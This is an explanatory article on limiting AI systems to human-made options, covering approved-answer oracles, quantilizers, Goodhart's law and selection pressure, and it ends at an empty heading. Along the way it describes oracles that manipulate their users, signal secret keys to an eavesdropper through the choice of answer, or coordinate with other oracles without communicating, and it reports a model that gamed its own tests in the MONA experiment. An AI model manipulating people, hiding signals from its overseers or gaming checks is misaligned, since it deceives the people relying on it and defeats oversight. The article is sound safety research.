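# Limiting an AI to human-made options as a safety measure

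## What the restriction is and how selection is measured

Limiting an AI to human-made options is a proposed safety measure. The system may choose only among things that people have already written, done or planned, or plausibly would. For example, two systems might each have the job of changing a reader's mind about some question. One writes its own message and may put any words in any order, while the other can only pick and send one of 1,000 archived letters that people wrote to each other. Both may know a great deal about the reader and have the same aim. Still, the second system seems less worrying, because a person wrote whatever it sends and presumably another person has read it.

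The restriction is based on the hope that human-made options are safer because people have survived exposure to what other people make. Readers have faced flattery, threats, propaganda and bad arguments for as long as there has been writing, and most have kept their judgment more or less intact. Nobody has a similar track record with messages that a powerful search has tuned against human judgment. A tiny, carefully chosen change to a picture can make an image classifier fail on it, and human reasoning may have similar weak spots that ordinary life seldom exposes but a machine free to invent might find. In the discussion under *Emergency learning*, an online post about what to do if superintelligent AI were six months away, a commenter who favored a list of human-supplied answers wrote, "Could a human have given this answer? Well, yes, because a human did." Another commenter replied that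 such a list does not make the AI safe and only makes it much harder for the AI to do anything at all.

The track record of human-made messages is also weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. People survived these messages as they happened to arrive, mostly without anyone choosing the worst possible one for each reader. Even so, some human-made messages, such as cult teachings and propaganda, have done harm. The restriction stops the AI from inventing messages but still lets it select among existing ones, and it is far from obvious how much harm selection alone can do.

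The option set is the collection of answers, actions, texts or plans that the AI may choose from. The selector is the part of the system that scores the options and picks one. The capability cost is the useful performance that designers give up because better options lie outside the option set.

### Three forms of the restriction

The strictest form is a fixed list. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) studies an oracle, an AI that can only answer questions, whose designers restrict it to a list of answers and make sure that none of them could lead to its escape. *Contest*, an announcement offering $1,000 for good questions to put to an oracle, gives a reason for trusting this design: with only a few possible answers, there is little room for manipulation. Having few answers is a separate ground for trust from having human-made ones, since a list of ten machine-written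 answers is short, while everything that people have ever posted online is human-made but very long.

A looser form is sampling from what people would do. The designers build a model of human behavior, which gives a base distribution, meaning the probability that people, or a model of people, would take each option if nobody were optimizing anything. The system then draws from that distribution. It may produce a sentence that no person ever wrote, so long as a person might well have written it. Usually some selection is added, since a pure imitator would do no better than the people it imitates. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization in Berkeley, announced one such design, Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which samples from the best of what people would do. A commenter under *Emergency learning* suggested training the model only on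 correctly answered questions, so that it predicts what a person would type given that the person gets the answer right. This is also a kind of selection, even though the system only imitates. The objection to this suggestion was that a large enough range of answers will include some answer such that a person who gives it would most likely write something dangerous.

Then there is the penalty. The system may do anything, but it loses points as its behavior departs from a model of human behavior, so that it maximizes something like

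score − β × (distance from human behavior),

where the designers choose the number β. A large β keeps the system close to people and a small one gives it more freedom. A penalty of this kind, or a hard rule with the same purpose, is called an imitation constraint. Under a fixed list an unlisted option is impossible, and under sampling an inhuman option is improbable. Under a penalty it is merely expensive, and a big enough gain in score may pay for it.

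### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Suppose the designers of the archive system want readers to end up better informed. They cannot measure that directly, so they have the selector maximize a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as whether the reader clicks a button marked "this changed my mind". Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to diverge from the real goal when someone selects for it strongly. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) recounts that Keith Hoskin later reworded it, Marilyn Strathern popularized it, and researchers have only recently tried to formalize it mathematically.

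*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of failure that the law covers. Limiting an AI to human-made options helps with some of them more than others.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If the proxy equals the goal plus random error, the letter with the highest score probably has both real merit and some luck. When merit and error follow bell curves with the same spread, a letter's expected merit is only half as far above average as its score. Restricting the options doesn't prevent this, because human letters also get noisy scores, and Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no inexact measure can avoid it. The problem is fairly mild, since in this simple model picking the top letter is still the best choice, even though the result will disappoint.

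The restriction has its strongest case in extremal Goodhart, where a proxy tracks the goal well over the ordinary range but strong selection pushes into a region where it doesn't. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds what the instruments can tolerate, so that the reading no longer matches the damage in the usual way. Similarly, the ordinary letters that change minds may well be the ones with good reasons in them, but a text that a machine has tuned without limit to change minds might contain no reasons at all. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, note that "typical" outputs avoid this failure. They suggest that manipulation of humans may be an instance of it, because typical actions don't manipulate anyone but the options that score extremely well on the proxy tend to be outliers that do. If human-made options are typical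 enough, the restriction keeps the selector out of the region where the proxy fails. But an archive of human-made options also has outliers, and a strong selector will pick them.

Causal Goodhart arises when somebody acts on the proxy in a way that bypasses the goal, like a teacher who raises grades without teaching anything. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example for text. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a learned score may come to reward length, and selecting for that score then yields longer answers that are no better. The restriction prevents the cruder kind of tampering, because a system that only picks letters can choose long ones but can't pad them as a system that writes could. But sending a letter is still an intervention on the reader. If the archive contains a letter whose writer begs the recipient to say they are convinced,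 sending it may raise the number of clicks without making anyone better informed.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the possibly apocryphal story that British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, so some people began breeding cobras. An old archive offers some protection because its authors wrote before anyone knew what the selector would reward. When people keep supplying new options, as they do to social media feeds that only rank what people post, they can learn what scores well and write accordingly. The restriction does not prevent this and might even encourage it.

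So a human-made option set could plausibly block the extremal variant and part of the causal one. The benefit depends on how badly the proxy can go wrong. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which over-optimizing the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. It proves that which form applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure, that is, on how often very large errors occur. A finite archive limits the error to that of its worst letter, which is a sound mathematical reason to hope the restriction helps. However, the worst letter may still be very bad, and in a large archive nobody will have read it.

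### Selection pressure in bits

All of this depends on how strong the selection is, so it needs a unit. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed one in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It is based on the fraction of all possible outcomes that are at least as good, by the optimizer's own preferences, as the one it achieved. The selection pressure in bits is the base-two logarithm of the inverse of that fraction. Reaching the top half of outcomes takes one bit, and reaching the top quarter takes two. Picking one of N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits, so a single pick from 1,000 letters takes about 9.97 bits.

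The count depends on what would have happened without optimizing. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) represents this with a default distribution over the outcomes expected if the agent does nothing or takes some default action. For human-made options, the natural default is the base distribution. If one person in 1,000 would have sent a certain letter, a system that always sends it applies about 10 bits, however many other letters exist.

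When a selector must choose among whole existing items, each further bit of selection doubles the number of items it has to examine. John Wentworth illustrates this with hiring in *Selection Has A Quality Ceiling* (2021). An employer who tested all ten billion or so people on Earth would get only about 33 bits of selection, and could never find anyone better than the best person in the pool. The same ceiling makes the archive system safer but less capable, because it can't send a letter more manipulative than the most manipulative one in the archive, or more helpful than the most helpful one.

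### Why the size of the human-made unit matters

Suppose the system now shows the reader a page of 50 letters from the same 1,000, in an order it chooses. The page is an arrangement of human-written letters that no person composed. The system has 1,000 choices for the top slot, 999 for the next, and so on down to 951 for the last. The base-2 logarithm of the product is just under 500 bits. Even if the order made no difference, choosing which 50 letters to show would come to about 282 bits.

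A system could instead pick 100 words freely from a dictionary of 20,000. Each choice amounts to about 14.3 bits, so the whole text comes to about 1,430 bits. Although every word is human-made, this system is the same as the one described at the beginning that writes its own messages, except that its vocabulary is slightly limited.

These figures are upper limits. Most strings of 100 words are gibberish, so a large share of the 1,430 bits goes into producing readable English. A reader who looks at just the top three letters on the page receives only about 30 bits of selection. Bits also measure how narrowly a system chose, not how much the choice mattered. A single yes or no about whether to go to a hospital can matter more than the order of 50 letters.

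How much a restriction to human-made options excludes depends on the size of the human-made pieces. If each piece is a complete letter that a person wrote, the restriction excludes nearly every message that a machine might invent. If the pieces are sentences, it excludes much less, because the system could join one person's premise to another person's conclusion. If they are single words, it excludes almost nothing. Combining acceptable options into a sequence or whole that nobody approved is called composition, and it is a problem for short lists as well. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that even if every answer on a list is safe, some pairs of answers may not be.

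Composition also avoids the difficulty that Wentworth describes. A selector that applied 1,430 bits by picking a whole message would need an archive of about 2 to the power of 1,430 messages, which could not exist. A selector that applied them one word at a time would compare 20,000 options for each of 100 words. Those two million comparisons are trivial for a computer, provided the selector can judge an unfinished text well enough to choose the next word.

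### Measuring distance from human behavior

With sampling and with penalties there is often no list to count, and researchers instead measure how far the system's probabilities have moved from the base distribution. The usual measure is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). For each option, take the logarithm of the system's probability divided by the human probability, then average these logarithms using the system's probabilities as weights:

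KL = Σ P(option) × log₂ [P(option) / Q(option)],

where P is the system's distribution and Q is the human one. With base-two logarithms the result is in bits. With natural logarithms it is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Suppose people in some situation send a polite letter half the time and an angry letter half the time, and the system sends the angry one 90% of the time. The KL divergence is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. It would be zero if the system matched the human split, and exactly 1 bit if the system always sent the angry letter, the same as picking one of two equally likely options. It would be infinite if the system ever did something that has zero probability under the human distribution, so a limit on KL divergence rules out such actions.

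A system can make something very rare much more common and still have a small KL divergence, because the measure is an average. Suppose one of the two letters is vicious, and people would send it once in a million times. A system that sends it once in a hundred times does so 10,000 times as often as people would, but the KL divergence is only about 0.12 bits, less than a quarter of that in the previous example. A small divergence is therefore little reassurance if a single rare act could do great damage.

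Whether a given restriction is worth having depends on what the particular system's options are (including how large each human-made piece is), how much selection the system applies to them, what that selection did to the score and to any people affected, and what the designers lost by not allowing anything else. Neither bits nor KL divergence can settle the question.

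## An oracle that may only pick from a list of approved answers

Armstrong and O'Rorke's low-bandwidth oracle answers a question by outputting one item from a fixed list, L, and can't add a reason or a qualification. Armstrong (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, calls this an on-policy oracle because its answers are about the world in which people read them. A companion design, the counterfactual oracle, predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer.

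Nobody knows how capable future AI systems will be, or how easily they could manipulate people through their answers. Armstrong therefore assumes a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, it wants influence over the people who consult it, and some message exists that would give it that influence.

### Why a clean list removes the incentive

In Armstrong's model a questioner called Alice writes the list and promises the oracle a reward that depends on its answer and on later events. The oracle cares only about reward. It can earn some by giving a good answer, or it can give an answer that wins it influence, in which case it collects the maximum reward however bad the answer was. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the expected reward for an answer o is

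p(o) + (1 − p(o)) × R(o),

where p(o) is the probability that the answer wins influence and R(o) is the average reward that Alice would otherwise pay.

Suppose the best honest answer would earn a reward of 0.9, and a useless but manipulative answer has a 95% chance of winning influence. The oracle gives the manipulative answer. If Alice removes every answer that could win influence, p(o) is zero for each remaining answer and the expected reward is just R(o), so the oracle does best by giving the answer that Alice will reward most. It would still take influence if it could, but no remaining answer can win it any, so it gains nothing by trying. A filter on an AI that writes freely doesn't have this effect, because the AI still gains from finding a harmful message that the filter misses.

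The argument tolerates small mistakes. If no item has more than one chance in 1,000 of winning influence, and the best answer scores at least 0.01 more than the runner-up, the oracle still gives the best answer. But the argument fails if Alice misses even one item that is certain to win influence. If L has 1,000 items, a random choice would pick that item one time in 1,000, but this oracle would pick it every time. So Alice has to check every item, not just a sample.

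### What the check has to cover

Alice also has to check that each item on the list is safe as an answer to her particular question. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) mentions the extreme case of an oracle that may only answer yes or no. Even this oracle could do harm if it answered "yes" when asked whether a diabetic should stop taking insulin.

The oracle's choice of an item can also carry information that isn't in the item's text. Two spies can agree that "the weather is fine" means "attack at dawn", and nobody else who reads the sentence will notice. Armstrong represents the manipulative message as a secret key that the oracle is trying to pass to an eavesdropper, Eve, who sees everything Alice sees. A choice from 32 items conveys at most five bits, so it can't convey a six-bit key, however clever the oracle is. But Alice doesn't know how long the key is,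 so she has to guess and then make the list much shorter than her guess would allow.

Even if a million letters were all harmless and passed inspection, the choice among them could convey nearly 20 bits. (A limit on output length works much like the random sampling of a quantilizer.) The danger is hard to judge because the key is a stand-in for manipulation, and nobody knows how many bits actual manipulation would need. Armstrong thinks the number could be very small, or huge if the oracle had to convince a large group of sceptics.

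### Answers that make themselves true

Armstrong's example of a question is which company's stock will do best this year. L is a list of companies, and if the chosen company ends the year in r-th place, the oracle's reward is

R = (|L| − r) / (|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of companies. The top company earns 1 and the bottom one earns 0. Nobody would strike a company's name off the list as manipulative. But if investors trust the oracle, they will buy whatever it names, the price will rise, and the company may come top because the oracle named it. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, an online post, calls such answers self-fulfilling prophecies.

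Armstrong's condition for avoiding them is that the question be top answer preserving. This means that the same item ranks first whether items are ranked by the expected reward each would earn if the oracle said nothing or by the reward each would earn if the oracle announced that item. In that case the oracle mostly describes the outcome and does little to determine it.

A toy experiment in the same paper shows how a question can fail this condition. Armstrong trained a small neural network to pick the most profitable of 14 companies, drawn from 26 named A to Z. Company A had an expected profit of 23, B 22, C 21, and so on down the alphabet. In one version, the network's answer changed the profits. A, C, E and every second company after them gained 10 if picked, and the others lost 10 if picked. In a round where the list runs from B to O, B would have the highest expected profit if the network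 gave no answer. If the network picks B, B falls to 12 and C overtakes it, so a correct answer becomes false. If it picks C, C rises to 31 and the answer comes true. On average, picking E, G, I or K would also produce an answer that comes true. The network found the most profitable company more often in the version where its answer didn't affect profits.

An oracle can have several answers that would each prove correct if given, and it chooses among them. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) treats this choice as the real problem. Suppose a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will hear the answer. An answer of 0.1 would discourage everyone, an answer of 0.9 would bring in money and effort, and either would prove correct. Heitzig doesn't object to the influence, since people consult an oracle to be influenced, but proposes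 removing the choice by having the oracle report a set of probabilities that a rule fixes in advance. Shortening the list of approved answers doesn't remove the choice, because an oracle limited to 0.1 and 0.9 still decides whether the startup succeeds.

A fixed list prevents an oracle from phrasing its answer in a way that makes it come true, which Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, says an oracle with a lot of freedom in phrasing may do. But some answers can make themselves come true without clever phrasing. If the question is which bank will fail next, the list is just the names of banks, and naming one could start a run on it. Holtman adds that when people ask about future risks, they instead want a prediction that leads them to prevent the thing predicted. Alice would then have to reward the oracle for something other than being right, such as the harm that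 its warning prevented.

Armstrong's oracle has this problem because its reward depends on what happens after people read the answer. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a predictor without ever using the effects of its answers as a reward.

### Approved items in combination

Even if every answer on the list is safe by itself, some pairs of answers may not be. Suppose Alice asks a question with 1,024 possible answers, so that one answer conveys ten bits. If she thinks that is too many, she might ask for the answer in two parts of five bits each, so that each part is a choice among only 32 harmless items. But the two parts together still pick out one of 1,024 combinations, so splitting the answer doesn't reduce the oracle's freedom to choose. Checking the pairs as well soon becomes impractical, because a list of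 1,000 items has a million ordered pairs and a billion ordered triples.

How much this matters depends on when Alice rewards the oracles. In an example from Armstrong, one of 100 doors hides a prize and each of the others hides a trap. Alice asks Oracle 1 for the first digit of the right door's number and Oracle 2 for the second. A choice among ten digits conveys less than four bits, so neither oracle can pass on a six-bit key alone. But Alice can't reward either of them until she has opened a door, and by then both have answered. Each can therefore pass on three bits of the key, and both collect the maximum reward. They can do this without communicating, because Oracle 2 will finish the key if it has reason to think that Oracle 1 has released the first half, and Oracle 1, foreseeing this, releases it. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* suggests resetting an oracle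 after each question so that it can't manipulate people gradually, but that wouldn't help here, since the two oracles share no memory anyway.

Rewarding the oracle for each answer before asking the next question does help. Suppose instead that there are ten doors with ten more behind each, and that a sign behind the correct first door confirms the choice. Alice asks which first door to take and goes through it. If she sees the sign, she gives the oracle its full reward before asking about the second door. Nothing that happens later can affect that reward, so the oracle has no reason to use its first answer to set up a later one. This requirement, called the single-answer condition, limits Alice to questions that she can break into steps and verify one at a time.

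If the oracle still cares slightly about later rewards, Armstrong recommends asking questions where the honest answer earns a much higher reward than any other. Suppose the oracle gives later rewards a weight of 1%. If the honest answer earns 0.9 and the next best earns 0.5, choosing the next best would lose 0.4 to gain at most 0.01, so the oracle will answer honestly. If the next best earns 0.895, the oracle would lose only 0.005 and might choose it, so a near-tie at the top of the list is dangerous even when both answers are excellent.

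Some experimental evidence supports rewarding one step at a time. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) had a language model write test cases for a programming problem and then write code, which they scored by those same tests. They scored the tests only for being valid and correct. Ordinary training, in which the reward for the code also shaped how the model wrote tests, produced tests that were correct but far too easy. In some sets, every test had the same correct output, so trivial code could pass. The model got high scores, but its code did badly on better tests that it hadn't seen. When they trained each step only on its own reward, using the same scores, the model got lower scores but wrote better code. This isn't a trial of Armstrong's design, because the model wrote its tests freely instead of picking from a list, but it does show a system learning to exploit a check that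 looks at items separately. Rewarding each step separately can't prevent a cheat that fits into one step, such as code that recognizes the test inputs and prints the expected outputs.

Showing a page of documents also counts as one step. Armstrong describes news aggregators that feed users stories confirming their views as very weak manipulative oracles, and a system can manipulate users this way even when every document is accurate. Suppose a town is about to vote on replacing an old bridge. The archive has 20 honest yearly inspection reports, of which 14 found nothing wrong and six found cracks that workers later repaired. A system may show each voter five reports, and it would mislead them by showing only reports that found nothing or only reports that found cracks. A random draw would produce five reports of cracks only about once in 2,600 tries, so choosing that page takes about 11 bits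 of selection.

The order of reports can also mislead voters. If a page lists the report of a repair before the report of the crack, a voter who doesn't check the dates will think the repair failed.

An inspector who read the 20 reports one by one would correctly approve them all. Rewarding the system for one answer at a time wouldn't help either, because the whole page is one answer. The town would have to either approve entire pages, of which there are about 1.9 million if order counts, or set a fixed rule, such as showing all 20 reports by date, which would leave the system nothing to choose.

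### Choosing among research projects

Armstrong's most practical proposal is to have the oracle choose among projects that people have thought up. Alice has a list of 1,000 research projects and asks the oracle which is most likely to succeed. She funds its choice and another project drawn at random from the list. When both have run, she rewards the oracle if she judges that its choice did better.

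The random project gives Alice something to compare with. Without it, she would see how the chosen project turned out but not know whether the rest of the list would have done as well. A project that would come r-th out of 1,000 beats a randomly drawn rival in (1,000 − r)/999 of cases, which is the same as the reward in the stock-picking example. A single comparison therefore gives the oracle, on average, the reward it would get from a complete ranking, and Alice pays for two projects instead of 1,000. However, the oracle has little incentive to choose the best project over others near the top. The tenth-best project still wins about 99.1% of the time, so an oracle with even a slight interest in something else could name that one and lose almost no expected reward.

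Alice doesn't have to define success, because the oracle only has to predict which project she will prefer. She can therefore use it for goals that she would recognize but couldn't write down. The proxy is then her own verdict, which the oracle's answer may affect. If she knows which project the oracle chose, she may judge it more favorably, and its staff may work harder. Entrants in *Contest* had methods for avoiding this. One mixed the oracle's pick with random items and didn't tell the judges which was which. Another had people carry out three randomly drawn experiments before anyone learned how the oracle had ranked them.

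If the client instead asks for a forecast of how each project would do and funds the best one, the adviser can sometimes gain by lying. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) retells an example in which one action has a 50% chance of success and another has 25%. The adviser's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurs. If it reports honestly, the client takes the better action and the adviser's expected score is log₂ 0.5, or −1. If it falsely gives the better action a 20% chance, the client takes the worse one, on which the adviser's honest 25% earns an expected −0.81. The adviser scores higher by steering the client to the worse action because that action's outcome is more predictable. Inspecting the reported percentages would not expose the lie, since each is an ordinary number.

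Hudson discusses an alternative in which the adviser chooses the action and is rewarded according to how well things turn out. The research-project oracle works roughly this way. This removes the reason to prefer predictable failures, but the oracle still has an interest in who judges the outcome. A commenter under *Contest* considered an oracle that picks from a list of human-written courses of action when a hostile AI is about to appear. Even if one course would stop the hostile AI, the oracle might recommend another, under which the hostile AI wins and gives the oracle the maximum reward.

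### Whether a short list is worth having

The main objection to an oracle like this is that it can do very little. It can't explain itself or take follow-up questions, and somebody has to think of every answer beforehand. A choice from 1,000 items conveys about as much information as two random letters of the alphabet. Anyone who lets the same AI write freely will get more out of it, so competition gives people a reason to drop the restriction.

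*Contest* concedes that safety has a price here but maintains that these oracles can do "a surprising amount of good work".

 

The reply holds for some questions, because the value of a pick depends little on its length. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 candidate drugs works and each trial costs $1 million. Testing them in random order would cost about $500 million on average. A correct pick, which is only about ten bits of information, reduces that to $1 million. If the drugs are all about equally good, the pick is worth almost nothing, and if none of them works, the oracle can't supply one that does. So the design suits problems where people can easily produce candidates but struggle to tell which is best. This is an argument from examples, and neither Armstrong's paper nor the contest measured how much useful work such an oracle would do.

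*Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* reports that two entries shared the prize for the best use of a low-bandwidth oracle. In one, people write a short list of possible criticisms of a plan for building a safe AI, and the oracle picks one to pursue. They spend some time on that criticism and on another drawn at random, then reward the oracle if its pick was more useful. If the oracle picks badly, the most likely harm is wasted time.

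The other winning entry is the question of where to find evidence of the most serious crime now in progress or being planned. The approved answers pair every location on Earth with places to look there, such as a basement or a browser history. If the locations were ten-metre squares of land, there would be about 1.5 trillion of them, so picking one would convey about 40 bits, before counting the places to look. Nobody could check a list that long, and a list short enough to check would leave out most of the places where criminals hide things.

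## The quantilizer, which samples from the best of what people would do

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer draws its options from a model of human behavior rather than a list, so it can act in situations nobody prepared for. It picks at random from the highest-ranked options, whereas Armstrong's oracle always picks the item that earns it the most reward.

Suppose a charity wants a letter asking a donor for money. The base distribution gives the probability that a fundraiser would write each possible letter, and the proxy is the amount of money the letter is expected to bring in. The designers choose a fraction q, say 0.1. The quantilizer ranks the letters by proxy and counts down from the top until it has covered 10% of the base distribution's probability. It then draws one of those letters at random, in proportion to how often fundraisers would write it. With q = 1 the system imitates fundraisers,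 and as q shrinks toward zero it turns into a maximizer that picks the highest-scoring letter any fundraiser might write.

### The bound on hidden harm

Letters below the top tenth have no chance of coming up. The letters in the top tenth had a combined probability of 10% and now have 100%, so each becomes ten times as likely as before. (A letter that straddles the cutoff gets a smaller increase.) If γ(a) is the probability of option a under the base distribution and Q(a) is its probability under the quantilizer, then for every option

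Q(a) ≤ γ(a) / q.

Now let c(a) be the hidden harm of option a, meaning harm that the proxy leaves out. Nobody needs to know what c(a) is, but it can't be negative. Expected harm is the sum of each option's probability times its harm, so

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ [γ(a) / q] c(a) = (1/q) × Σ γ(a) c(a).

The last sum is the average harm people would do. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore does at most 10 times the expected harm of imitating people, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times.

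Suppose one human plan in a million causes a million units of harm and the others cause none. Imitating people then causes one unit of harm on average. A 0.01-quantilizer never picks the harmful plan if it scores below the top 1%. If the plan is in the top 1%, its probability rises from one in a million to one in 10,000, and the expected harm is 100 units. A maximizer that ranked the plan first would pick it every time and cause a million units of harm.

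The designers don't have to foresee the harm. MIRI gives the example of a system whose goal is to make money on the stock market and doesn't include avoiding a crash. If traders very rarely do things that cause crashes, a quantilizer that samples from traders' actions will also do them rarely, even though nobody told it that crashes are bad.

A 0.01-quantilizer applies log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits of selection. It caps how much more likely each option can become, whereas a limit on KL divergence restrains only an average.

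### Why no other selector does better

Taylor also proved that the quantilizer has the highest expected proxy score of any selector that guarantees expected harm of at most 1/q times the human average, whatever the hidden harm turns out to be.

To prove this, suppose q is 0.1 and another selector sends one letter 5% of the time, which is 50 times as often as fundraisers would. If all the hidden harm is in that letter, the selector multiplies expected harm by 50, when the limit is 10. So a selector that stays within the limit for every possible pattern of harm can't choose any option more than ten times as often as people would. The highest-scoring selector under that cap raises the best letter to its maximum probability, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to one, which is what a quantilizer does.

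A commenter under *Explained simply quantilizers*, an introductory online post, says the theorem is useful when the designers can easily specify a policy they know to be safe but know nothing about the harm except that it is never negative. If they know more, another selector may be better. For example, if no letter could cost the charity more than $50, the charity could just send the top-scoring one.

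The requirement that hidden harm can't be negative also excludes hidden benefits, and Taylor found that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad. Suppose half of all ordinary plans eventually do 1,000 units of good that the proxy misses, and the other half do 1,000 units of harm. When people choose the plans, the good and harm cancel out on average. But if the plans that score well are all harmful, a 0.1-quantilizer does 1,000 units of harm and none of the good. This is within the bound, because human plans do 500 units of harm on average when the benefits aren't counted, and the bound allows ten times that. Only plain imitation would be sure to keep the benefits along with the harms.

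### Which people the quantilizer samples from

The bound compares the quantilizer with people, so the choice of people matters a great deal. *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests asking many people to do the task and training a model to generate what they might do. A language model trained only to predict text could also be used, but its training data includes a lot of fiction, which may skew its predictions of what people do in some situations. For example, a model trained on many thrillers might overestimate how often people who lose their jobs take revenge.

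Even an accurate model may have learned from people the AI shouldn't imitate. Ranking by a proxy favors whoever is best at raising it, and these may be the people with the fewest scruples. If the charity's model learns from every appeal ever sent, it also learns from swindlers. Suppose one letter in 200 is fraudulent, and the fraudulent letters bring in the most money because their writers can promise anything. A 0.05-quantilizer would send a fraudulent letter 10% of the time, and a 0.005-quantilizer would send one every time. If the proxy were the number of people who change their minds, the ranking could favor propagandists in the same way.

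The designers could train the model only on letters by fundraisers they trust. This is like checking a list for an oracle, but a mistake does less harm. If they overlook a swindler whose letters make up a millionth of the base distribution, a 0.01-quantilizer has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of sending one of those letters each time, whereas a maximizer might send only those.

Suppose they go further and model just one excellent fundraiser. A very good model might predict with 99% confidence exactly what she will write, which leaves almost nothing to select from. All the alternatives together would make up only 1% of the base distribution, so even if every one were better than her usual letter, a 0.1-quantilizer would send one of them only 10% of the time. A less accurate model would spread its predictions over more letters, but some of that spread would come from the model's errors and not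 from anything she would write.

One possible answer is to vary the circumstances slightly, so that the model predicts what she would write if the room were a little warmer or if she had just thought of a random word. This should produce letters she could easily have written but didn't, only because they never occurred to her. This works less well when the changed circumstance affects the decision, as temperature does when someone decides whether to wear a jacket. The designers could instead model many people, who already differ from one another, but they would then have to worry about swindlers again.

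A parent in the discussion under *Explained simply quantilizers* asked whether a superintelligence could fill the top tenth with thousands of trivial variations on one dangerous option. The parent's children earn points for trying new foods, and the family has similar arguments about which trivial changes make a food count as new. The trick wouldn't work if the options come from a model of people, because all the variations together get only the probability that a person would choose one of them. It would work if the designers instead gave every possible text equal weight.

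Building a rough quantilizer is easy. The designers draw 100 letters from the model, score them, and send one of the top ten at random. Sending the single best, known as best-of-n, is a common and simpler approximation. But to find one letter in the top millionth, the system has to draw and score about a million. For a smaller q, it would have to search for good options instead of relying on random draws, and nobody has a settled way to train it to do that while respecting the cap. A commenter on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, calls training quantilizers an open problem, and LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Researchers have nevertheless tested simple versions in video games.

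### How hard to select

A smaller q gives a higher score and a weaker guarantee. Armstrong has analyzed how the choice of q can go wrong. Suppose the base distribution has 1,000 equally likely letters. The three that would raise the most money are fraudulent, the next 97 are honest and good, and the rest are mediocre. With q = 0.1, the charity sends a good honest letter 97% of the time. With q = 0.003, it always sends a fraudulent one, and with q = 1, it usually sends a mediocre one. If all of the top 100 letters were fraudulent, no choice of q would work well. In such a case, Armstrong argues, the designers have chosen a terrible proxy.

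He also considers a system that picks at random among options that score close to the best. This avoids mediocre letters but runs a greater risk of picking harmful ones. If the three fraudulent letters would each raise $1,000 and the best honest letter $200, a system that picks only from letters within 10% of the best would always pick a fraudulent one.

Armstrong's remedy is to make sure that a safe and effective plan exists. Suppose an AI gets credit for making one paperclip and none for making more. Its designers leave it some steel, simple machinery for melting and stretching it, and a pair of robot arms. People can see that this is enough to make a paperclip. If one safe plan works, many similar plans probably work too, so harmless plans should make up most of the top fraction.

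*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves a theorem based on the same idea. It considers an agent that can stay in any state but sees a false reward in some of them, such as a robot whose reward reading is too high in the shower. The agent explores every state, then goes to a random one whose observed reward is above a threshold. If k of N states are corrupt, the threshold is 1 − √(k/N).

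Suppose 4 of 10,000 states are corrupt and true rewards run evenly from 0 to 1. About 200 states reach the threshold of 0.98. Even if all four corrupt states are among them, the agent ends up in one only about 2% of the time, while a maximizer could end up in one every time. The theorem relies on high-reward states greatly outnumbering corrupt ones, not on anything about human behavior. Nothing guarantees that fundraising letters meet this condition.

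Designers who know how accurate their proxy is can calculate q. Taylor showed that if the proxy differs from the true value by at most k on average across human options, then a quantilizer gives the best guaranteed true value. Suppose proxy scores run evenly from 0 to 1. The average score in the top fraction q is 1 − q/2, and in the worst case all the error is in that fraction, which subtracts k/q. The designers therefore maximize

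1 − q/2 − k/q,

and the best choice is q = √(2k). If the average error is 0.005, q should be 0.1 and the guaranteed value is 0.90. If the average error is 0.125, q should be 0.5 and the guaranteed value falls to 0.50. So a worse proxy calls for weaker selection.

*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (Gillen, 2023) proposes estimating the proxy's error from examples that the designers held back from its training. Gillen's system also tracks its uncertainty about each option's true value. In his toy calculations, the best selector was often an ordinary quantilizer, but sometimes it also skipped the very top options because their estimates were too noisy. Skipping options only when there is evidence that their scores are unreliable makes more sense than always skipping the top. A commenter under *Explained simply quantilizers* suggested the latter, for instance by sampling between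 the 85th and 95th percentiles, but if nobody knows where the harm lies, this slice has the same worst case as the top 10% and a lower average score.

Provable limits on error can be very loose in practice. Gillen cites a method that could guarantee only that a program for reading handwritten digits had an error rate below about 16%, although the true rate was about 1.8%. A quantilizer that relied on such a guarantee would select much more weakly than it needed to. Gillen acknowledges that designers will be tempted to bypass the limit.

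He also roughly estimates how much the method limits capability, though he warns readers not to trust the estimate too far. He suggests that a 0.001-quantilizer is about as capable as the best of 1,000 people. This could be a big improvement for the charity, which would regularly get letters that only its best fundraiser might write, but it might not help at all with a problem that no person has come close to solving.

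### One plan or ten steps

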